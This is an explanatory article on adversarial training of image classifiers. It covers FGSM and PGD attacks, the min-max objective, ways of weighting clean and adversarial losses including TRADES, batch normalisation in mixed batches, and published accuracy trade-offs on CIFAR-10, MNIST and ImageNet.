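# Adversarial training: the mixed clean and adversarial loss and the cost of generating adversarial examples for every mini-batch

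## What happens in one step of adversarial training?

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input are less likely to cause a wrong answer. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each input in the way that most damages the network's answer, and the network learns to answer the altered input correctly. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists the method among three kinds of defence that have proved resilient. It also warns that accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls, and that training takes a lot of computation because the attack has to run throughout.

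Researchers developed the method on neural networks that classify images. Such a network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and computes a score for every possible label. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. A *loss* measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is close to zero when the correct label scores far above the others and large when a wrong label scores far above the correct one. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss.

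The training program decides which way to change the weights by computing a *gradient*, the list of rates at which the loss would change if each weight grew a little. It runs the network on the input to get the loss, then works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. Together, these two steps are a *forward-backward pass*. Moving the weights a small distance against the gradient lowers the loss. Data sets are usually too large to process in full before every update, so the program splits them into *mini-batches* of, say, 128 examples and updates the weights after each batch.

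The backward run can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel became a little brighter. An attack uses this gradient, which ordinary training doesn't need, to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the network fail. An input altered in this way is an *adversarial example*, and an unaltered one is a *clean example*. The attack has to stay within a *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change it may make to any single input value. A common budget for images is 8/255, which means that no value may move by more than 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

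*Clean accuracy* is the share of clean test examples that a trained network classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, which should be named because stronger attacks give lower figures. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported both for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. A network trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 95.2%, but a 20-step attack cut this to 3.5%. After adversarial training, the same kind of network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against that attack and 56.1% against a weaker, one-step attack.

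### The attack

The one-step attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who called it the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). Its formula is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is ∇ₓL, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its entries is positive or negative. Every input value therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula is based on the idea that the loss is almost linear in the input close to x. For a linear function, each input value contributes separately to the change in loss, so moving each one as far as ε allows raises the loss the most.

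A logistic classifier is simple enough that we can compute the attack by hand. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score s, then predicts the label +1 if s is positive and −1 if s is negative. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)), where y is the correct label and log is the natural logarithm. In this example, the weights are (1, −2, 0.5), the input is (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the correct label is +1 and the attack's budget is 0.2.

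| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | |
| Clean value | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Weight × clean value | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.378 | 0.755 | −0.189 | |
| Attacked value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Weight × attacked value | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The clean score of 0.5 is positive, so the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.474. The gradient is negative for the first and third inputs and positive for the second, so FGSM lowers the first and third by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2. The score drops to −0.2, the prediction becomes wrong, and the loss rises to log(1 + exp(0.2)) = 0.798.

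The score fell by 0.7, which is the budget (0.2) times the sum of the weights' absolute values (3.5). Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic classifiers, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. They also use the linear case to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. If an input has n values and the average size of a weight is m, the attack can shift the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of values, and an image has thousands, even though no single value moves by more than ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their logistic classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) raised this to 99%.

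In a deep network the loss bends as the input moves, so the direction that looks worst at the clean input may stop being the worst partway to the edge of the budget. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps and computing a fresh gradient at each new position:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the number of steps is K. The projection Π moves any input value that is more than ε from its clean value back to that limit. For images, the attack also keeps every value within the valid brightness range. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to minimizing the negative of the loss.

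On the logistic example, PGD with a step size of 0.1, starting from the clean input, reaches (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) after two steps. A third step would go to (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). FGSM gives the same point, as it must for a linear score. In deep networks the two attacks give different results. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 each. The steps could total 14/255, more than the budget of 8/255, so the attack can reach the limit, change direction and move along it. They started each run at a random point within the budget instead of at the clean image.

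### The objective

Mądry and colleagues put attack and training into a single formula, which much later work has adopted:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The perturbation δ may be anything within the budget, and E denotes the average over examples. The *inner maximisation* is the attack, which searches for the δ that makes the loss on an example as large as possible while the weights are fixed. The *outer minimisation* is the training, which searches for weights that make this largest loss small on average. A small value guarantees a low average loss under any permitted perturbations, because none can raise the loss above the maximum. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which PGD may miss. The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and an attack that follows gradients uphill may stop at a low one.

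To see how much this matters, they ran PGD 20 times on the same image from random starting points. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs ended at similar values. They then took five test images and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, so the runs had not all found the same peak. There appear to be many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so training loses little by running PGD only once per example. The sample of images was small, though, and they concede that there may be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods do not find. Stopping early also weakens the attack. Their adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so the seven-step attack used in training fell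 somewhat short of the worst case.

The outer problem raises a difficulty of its own. Training needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights, and the worst δ itself depends on the weights. It might seem necessary to work out how the attack would shift in response to each change of the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, removes the need under certain conditions. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the attacked input:

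∇_θ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Intuitively, the perturbation δ* already maximizes the loss, so the small shift in δ* caused by a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. The training program can therefore treat the attacked input as fixed data and compute the gradient as usual.

The logistic example meets the conditions, since none of its weights is zero and only one perturbation maximizes the loss. The gradient at the attacked input is (−0.165, −0.165, −0.110). An update with a step size of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, changes the weights to (1.165, −1.835, 0.610) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.798 to 0.733. An update of the same step size with the gradient at the clean input lowers the worst-case loss only to 0.745. It lowers the loss on the clean input slightly more, from 0.474 to 0.417, compared with 0.422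 for the adversarial update.

Training real networks breaks the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, create kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues dismiss this problem because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. PGD also finds a local peak in the loss instead of the highest one. The same researchers argue that training on the gradient there still lowers the loss for attacks near that peak, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading when the attack is much weaker than the worst case.

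Ties between equally harmful perturbations are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Volkan Cevher, gives a simple case in his lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). A model has a single weight θ, the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θ·δ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and the update pushes θ below zero. But |θ| was already at its minimum, so a step of any size increases the worst-case loss, and δ = −1 is now the most harmful attack. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case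 loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at θ = 0 it rises in both directions. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same danger for text models, where a different adversarial example can become the worst after the update, with a higher loss than the old one had.

This flaw may do little harm in actual training. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines the gradients of several adversarial examples to find a direction that does reduce the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training gave better results on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (which rescales values between layers), and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks that the flaw does not seem to matter in practice.

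The case for using this gradient therefore rests mainly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply but that training works anyway, at least against the type of perturbation used in training. However, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that when attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other, they may never converge, even if the classifier is linear and a robust solution exists. *AT-Field* (2026) identifies a similar problem between mini-batches, whose updates can counteract one another and make training cycle.

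### The training loop

One step of adversarial training, broadly as Cevher sets it out, runs as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of clean examples and their labels from the training set.
2. Attack each example with the network's current weights. For PGD, start at a random point within the budget and take K steps; for FGSM, take one. The weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Run the network on the attacked inputs and compute the average loss against the original labels. Many versions also add the loss on the clean examples, with a weight for each part.
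4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the attacked inputs as fixed, and move the weights a small distance against it.
5. Discard the attacked inputs and return to line 1.

Line 2 takes the most compute, since every attack step needs its own forward-backward pass before the update. Line 3 keeps the original labels on the assumption that a change within the budget is too small to alter what the picture shows.

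Line 4 treats the attacked inputs as fixed, so the update ignores how the attack will change with the new weights. FGSM leaves little choice, because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and passes no gradient back. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried attacks that do pass a gradient back, so that the update could account for this change, but training with them improved accuracy on clean digits less than training with FGSM had. They suggest that the examples from these attacks may have been easier to classify.

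They also tested whether random noise could replace the attack, which would make line 2 take almost no computation. On MNIST, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. After training with noise that moved each pixel up or down by ε at random, the error rate was 86.2%, and with noise of random size up to ε, it was 90.4%. Training with FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas the effects of an attack's changes add up.

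The loop discards its adversarial examples because each one exploits the weights as they were when the attack ran, and the update then changes those weights to make that example less harmful. Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest how much weaker an attack is when it is computed using a different network's weights. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 50.0% of images that seven-step PGD had attacked using the network's own weights. Accuracy was 64.2% when PGD used the weights of a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used those of a copy trained only on clean images. A set of adversarial examples prepared once, before training, would probably lose effectiveness in much the same way. However, the comparison exaggerates how much an attack weakens from one mini-batch to the next, because a single update moves the weights only a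 little.

Adversarial training has involved refreshing the examples from the start. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and trained on them. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. At the time, they wanted to improve accuracy on clean digits. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the inner layers.

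Their attack was too slow for them to go much further. It looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network give a chosen wrong label l, by minimising c·|r| + L(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that takes many steps. The right value of the constant c differs from image to image, so the attack had to repeat the whole optimisation with different values until it found one that worked. It could then use further runs to refine that value, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Goodfellow and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2013 paper, wrote that the amount of computation had made extensive experiments difficult and training on adversarial examples impractical. FGSM needs one gradient per example and no search, so it was fast enough to generate new adversarial examples for every mini-batch using the current weights.

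## How are clean and adversarial examples combined in the loss?

Once FGSM had made it practical to attack every mini-batch, researchers had to decide how much the attacked examples should count. Goodfellow and colleagues kept the clean examples and gave each one an attacked partner. Their loss is a weighted average of the two:

L_mixed = α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x′, y)

Here x′ is the FGSM example made from x, and both terms use the same label y. The weight α is a hyperparameter, which the researcher chooses before training. At α = 1 this is ordinary training, and at α = 0 the network trains only on adversarial examples. The *adversarial share*, w, is the fraction of the total weight on adversarial examples, which is 1 − α in this loss.

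Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments, so w was 50%. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values, though they acknowledged that some might work better.

In the logistic example, the loss was 0.474 on the clean input and 0.798 on the attacked one, so with α = 0.5 the mixed loss is 0.636. Its gradient is the average of the two separate gradients. A step of size 1 against this gradient lowers the clean loss to 0.420 and the worst-case loss to 0.739. Both values fall between those from the purely clean update (0.417 and 0.745) and the purely adversarial update (0.422 and 0.733).

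On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues wanted better accuracy on clean digits as well as robustness. They used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and trained it with dropout. Adding the adversarial term cut the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on the 10,000 test digits. The network still misclassified some adversarial versions of the training digits, so they enlarged each layer from 240 units to 1,600. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four runs ended at 0.77% and a fifth at 0.83%. The average of 0.782% was the best published result for networks that get no information about how the pixels are arranged, but statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%.

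Robustness improved much more, with FGSM error falling from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that test used the same one-step attack as the training. FGSM examples computed on an ordinarily trained network fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often (19.6%) than examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. An attack normally works best with the target's own gradient, so this suggests that the gradient had become a poorer guide to the network's weaknesses. The network was also still confident in its wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 81.4%.

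The formula and its untuned weight are still used. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small artificial networks with the same loss and α = 0.5.

### Replacing part of the batch

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to control the number of adversarial examples separately from their weight. Their loss for a mini-batch of m examples, k of them attacked, is:

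Loss = [ Σ over clean L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · Σ over attacked L(x′ᵢ, yᵢ) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Each clean example has a weight of 1 and each adversarial example a weight of λ. The weighted sum of the losses is divided by the sum of the weights, so the loss is a weighted average. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses mini-batches of m = 32 examples, of which k = 16 are adversarial, and sets λ = 0.3.

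1. Read 32 clean examples from the training set.
2. Attack the first 16 with the network's current weights.
3. Put the attacked versions in place of their originals, leaving the other 16 examples clean.
4. Update the network once on this batch of 32.

Their attack took one step towards the label with the lowest predicted probability. They drew a separate budget of up to 16/255 for each example, because networks trained with a single budget became robust only to that budget. They trained on clean examples alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 training steps, which let them reuse one partly trained network as the starting point for many experiments.

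Suppose a batch has 16 clean examples with an average loss of 0.8 and 16 adversarial examples with an average loss of 2.4. The clean losses add up to 12.8. The adversarial losses add up to 38.4, and multiplying by λ = 0.3 gives 11.52. The total weight is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, so the loss is (12.8 + 11.52) / 20.8 ≈ 1.17.

The attacked examples hold 4.8 of the 20.8 units of weight, so the adversarial share is 23%. In general:

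w = λk / ((m − k) + λk)

Replacing each sum by its average times the number of examples turns the loss into (1 − w) × (average clean loss) + w × (average adversarial loss). Goodfellow and colleagues used this form, with α = 1 − w. Kurakin and colleagues' settings therefore correspond to α = 0.77. With half the batch attacked, they would have needed λ = 1 to match α = 0.5.

The share refers to the weights, not to each part's contribution to the loss. In the example above, the attacked images have 23% of the weight but contribute 47% of the loss (11.52 out of 24.32) because they are harder to classify. Gradients also tend to be larger where the loss is larger, so a small adversarial share can still strongly influence the update.

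The two settings, k and λ, affect w in different ways. If λ is 1, the share is simply the fraction of the batch that the attack alters. If k equals m, every example is attacked, λ cancels out and w is 100% whatever its value. With λ held at 0.3, the share rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Attacked examples out of 32 (k) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share (w) | 4% | 9% | 23% | 47% | 100% |

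Only k changes the amount of computation, since it sets how many examples the program has to attack.

Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that replacing clean examples with adversarial ones differed from earlier practice. Adding adversarial copies to a batch of 32 clean images doubles it to 64 inputs, and the network learns from both versions of every image in the same update. Replacing some of the clean images keeps the batch at 32 inputs, but each image appears in only one version. The clean and adversarial averages then come from different images, so the loss matches the one computed from both versions only on average over many random batches.

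*Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) removes the pairing of clean images with their adversarial copies from a method that uses adversarial examples to raise clean accuracy. An ordinarily trained network classified 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly. Adding a one-step adversarial copy of every training image raised this to 77.5%, and replacing 20% of the images with adversarial versions raised it to 76.6%. Accuracy can therefore improve without pairing, but it is less clear whether pairing helps, because the unpaired version also trained on only a fifth as many adversarial examples.

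Some recent methods control the share of adversarial examples in the batch instead of weighting the clean and adversarial terms in the loss. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes a scheme that attacks half of each batch and leaves the other half clean. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), each example stays clean with probability M/(M + N) and otherwise gets one of N equally likely perturbation budgets. The average adversarial share is therefore N/(M + N), which would be 80% with four budgets and M = 1.

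### Training on adversarial examples alone

Mądry and colleagues left out the clean term, so w is 100%. The training program replaces every input with its attacked version and uses clean images only as starting points for the attack.

A clean term may seem unnecessary in the min-max objective because the attacker can choose a perturbation of zero, so the worst-case loss on an example is never lower than its clean loss. A network with zero worst-case loss would also classify every clean example correctly.

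In real networks the loss stays well above zero, so the clean and adversarial aims compete for the network's limited capacity. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every input, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. A clean term discourages this outcome because it still rewards correct answers on images whose attacked versions the network cannot classify correctly.

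Including a clean term also loosens the bound that the mixed loss places on the adversarial loss. Since losses are never negative, the average adversarial loss can be at most the mixed loss divided by w. The two losses are equal when w is 100%, but with the 23% share used by Kurakin and colleagues, the adversarial loss could be up to 4.3 times the mixed loss.

### Penalising a change in the prediction

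A third kind of loss compares the network's two predictions with each other. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the robust error, the share of examples that the network gets wrong when an attacker may alter them. One part, the natural error, consists of examples that it already gets wrong without an attack. The rest, the boundary error, consists of examples that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

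L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, x′ is any input within the perturbation budget around x, and D measures how far apart the two predictions are. The original paper writes the coefficient as 1/λ and allows a range of loss functions for D. Later work usually calls the coefficient β and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *SORA* (2026) does:

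D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero when the predictions p and q are identical, and it grows as they move apart.

The correct label appears only in the first term, so the attack searches for the input that changes the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was right. The attack cannot start from the clean image, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise before the first step. They also point out that the second term can use unlabelled images.

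In TRADES, the clean loss always keeps its full weight, and β, which has no upper limit, multiplies a term that measures only stability. In contrast, w divides a fixed total between two losses that both measure how well the network predicts the correct label. A common setting, β = 6, therefore shouldn't be converted into an adversarial share of 6/7, or 86%.

Three cases, each with two possible labels, show the difference. In the first, the network is right about the clean image, but the attack changes its answer. In the second, the network is wrong about the clean image, and the attack has no effect. In the third, the network gives both labels equal probability for every input. For simplicity, both methods' attacks lead to the same prediction in each case.

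| Probability of the correct label, clean → attacked | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Divergence | Mixed loss, w = 50% | TRADES, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.335 | 0.570 | 2.232 |
| 0.2 → 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The mixed loss is lowest for the network that is right on the clean image but unstable, and highest for the network that is always wrong. TRADES with β = 6 gives the unstable network the highest loss. No value of the weight w makes the mixed loss rank the unstable network highest, because the network that is always wrong has both the highest clean loss and the highest adversarial loss.

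When β is very large, the loss is lowest if perturbations don't change the network's predictions. If the network cannot achieve this while separating the classes, it will give the same answer for every input. Zhang and colleagues built an example in which the correct label alternates between short stretches of a line, each as long as the perturbation budget. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the accurate classifier as β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

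β acts like a mixing weight when the network is certain of the correct label on the clean image. The divergence then equals the ordinary adversarial loss, because only the correct label contributes to the sum. The less certain the network is, the more the divergence differs from that loss.

A loss can also contain both kinds of coefficient. Adversarial logit pairing (2018) mixes the clean and adversarial losses and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's raw scores on the two versions of an image.

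### Symbols that change their meaning

Papers use the same few Greek letters for these coefficients but attach them to different terms. In Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, λ multiplies the clean loss:

L = L_adv + λ · L_clean

In the loss of Ye and colleagues, the adversarial term has 1/(1 + λ) of the total weight. At λ = 0.3 that would be 77%, whereas the same λ gives 23% in the loss of Kurakin and colleagues when half the batch is attacked. Ye and colleagues also use the batch differently, averaging the clean loss over all of it and the adversarial loss over a selected part, so the selected examples count in both terms.

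Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use α to multiply the adversarial loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues use it to multiply the clean loss. Here β multiplies the clean loss. After each pass through the data, they set α to the network's accuracy on clean training images and β to 1 − α. If the network classifies 60% of those images correctly, the adversarial share is 60% in the next pass, and it rises as clean accuracy improves. The loss also includes a term, not covered by w, that penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the clean and attacked images.

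The meaning of the coefficient in TRADES also varies between papers. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) writes TRADES with λ multiplying the divergence, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on robustness, whereas in the original it puts less. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), which trains a network to imitate a robust one, a larger β puts more emphasis on clean examples, the opposite of β in TRADES.

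| Loss | Coefficient | What a larger value favours | Adversarial share (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | α | Clean loss | 1 − α |
| Kurakin and colleagues | λ | Adversarial loss | λk / ((m − k) + λk) |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | – | 100% |
| Ye and colleagues | λ | Clean loss | 1 / (1 + λ) |
| Waseda and colleagues | α and β | α: adversarial loss; β: clean loss | α / (α + β) |
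| TRADES | β, or 1/λ | Stable predictions | No equivalent |

Two losses can give clean and adversarial examples the same relative weights and still train a model differently, because their total weights can differ. Goodfellow and colleagues use weights that add up to 1, and Kurakin and colleagues divide by the total weight. Ye and colleagues use weights that add up to 1 + λ, so raising λ makes the whole loss larger and also shifts the balance between clean and adversarial examples. With plain gradient descent, a larger loss also means larger updates, unless the researcher lowers the step size.

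### Batch normalisation in mixed batches

So far the loss on each example has depended only on that example and the network's weights. With batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, it also depends on the other examples in the mini-batch. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's average over the mini-batch, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In a mixed batch, the attacked images therefore alter the average and standard deviation used to normalise the clean images, and vice versa. In testing, the layer instead uses running averages of these statistics collected during training.

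Kurakin and colleagues recommended batch normalisation for ImageNet and found it important to include both clean and adversarial examples in every batch. But their evidence for robustness came mainly from one-step attacks, and their network had little resistance to multi-step attacks.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite view in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. Their method, AdvProp, is meant to raise accuracy on clean images. It adds an attacked copy of each image and weights the two losses equally, so w is 50%. Earlier attempts to train this way on large data sets had lowered clean accuracy. They suspected that clean and attacked images produce features with different distributions, so normalisation statistics computed over both suit neither. They therefore gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and shared all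 the other weights. After training, they discarded the layers for attacked images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, from 84.5% to 85.2%.

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) applied the idea to robustness. They trained a 152-layer network on ImageNet with a 30-step attack and a budget of 16/255, then tested it with a 2,000-step attack that targeted a randomly chosen wrong label. With α = 0.5 and shared batch normalisation, the network classified 20.9% of the attacked images correctly. Training without clean images raised this to 39.2%. Keeping the clean images but using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images gave 38.3%, so most of the harm from the clean images came from sharing those layers.

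The 38.3% was measured with the layers for attacked images. With the layers for clean images, the same network had a clean accuracy of 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of an ordinarily trained one. The layers can't be matched to each image at test time because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, it is not known then whether an image has been attacked.

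In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined which part of the separation matters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, a ten-step attack and a budget of 8/255. They separated only the statistics (averages and standard deviations) in some networks and only the learned scale and shift in others. They tested the networks with ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

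| Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Everything separate, tested with the adversarial set | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Everything separate, tested with the clean set | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Only scale and shift separate, tested with the adversarial set | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
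| Only statistics separate, tested with the adversarial set | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |

The network with shared layers looks almost as robust as the best of the others under PGD, but it has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. Anyone who tested a mixed loss with PGD alone could easily have missed this.

At this budget, either kind of separation restores most of the robustness. At 16/255, however, separating only the scale and shift gave 23.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as full separation (23.14%), while separating only the statistics gave 10.64%. This counts against the explanation based on mismatched averages. So does another of their experiments, in which swapping the statistics used for clean and attacked images hardly changed robustness.

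They also found a flaw in the earlier evidence that clean and attacked images have very different distributions. Xie and Yuille had compared statistics from two sets of layers whose scales and shifts also differed. With the same scale and shift, the statistics of clean and attacked images were close, and attacks changed them about as much as random noise of the same size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose instead that accuracy on clean images and robustness are two separate tasks, and that the network needs some separate weights for each.

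Shared layers do not always cause such a collapse. In Waseda and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network with shared layers was 46.50% accurate under AutoAttack, and separate layers raised this only to 47.96%. A larger network gained more, from 41.17% to 47.31%. Their loss included the penalty on differences between internal representations, which may have protected the networks with shared layers. They attribute the gain to cleaner statistics, but their separate layers also had their own scales and shifts, so either could explain it. At test time they use the layers trained on attacked images for every input, so they don't have to guess whether an image is clean.

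## How does the weight between the two terms affect accuracy and robustness?

Putting more weight on adversarial examples usually makes a network more robust and less accurate on clean inputs, but the amount of clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained varies widely. Kurakin and colleagues measured this tradeoff on ImageNet by changing k, the number of adversarial examples in each mini-batch of 32. The adversarial shares in the table assume that λ stayed at 0.3, as in their main experiments.

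| Attacked images out of 32 (k) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial share (w) | 0% | 4% | 9% | 23% | 47% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack, ε = 2/255 | 31.5% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 73.8% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy under a one-step attack, ε = 16/255 | 29.7% | 65.8% | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 75.8% |

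The first four attacked images in each mini-batch, with only 4% of the weight, raised accuracy at the larger budget by 36 points. Using more attacked images raised it by at most another 10 points. The first three clean accuracy figures differ by less than the sampling error, which is about 0.4 points for a test set of 50,000 images. Going from 16 attacked images to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and added almost no robustness, so most experiments used 16.

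The test attack, like the training attack, took a single step. Under an iterative attack with ε = 16/255, their adversarially trained network classified only 1.5% of images correctly. The table therefore doesn't show how much weight the adversarial term needs for a network to resist PGD.

### The weight under stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES against PGD attacks at ten values of its coefficient β. On CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer network with a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to 8/255, and attacked it with 20 steps. On MNIST, they used a small network, a budget of 0.1 and 40 steps.

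| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 99.33% | 93.87% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 99.31% | 94.32% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 99.29% | 95.45% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
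| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 99.16% | 95.65% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

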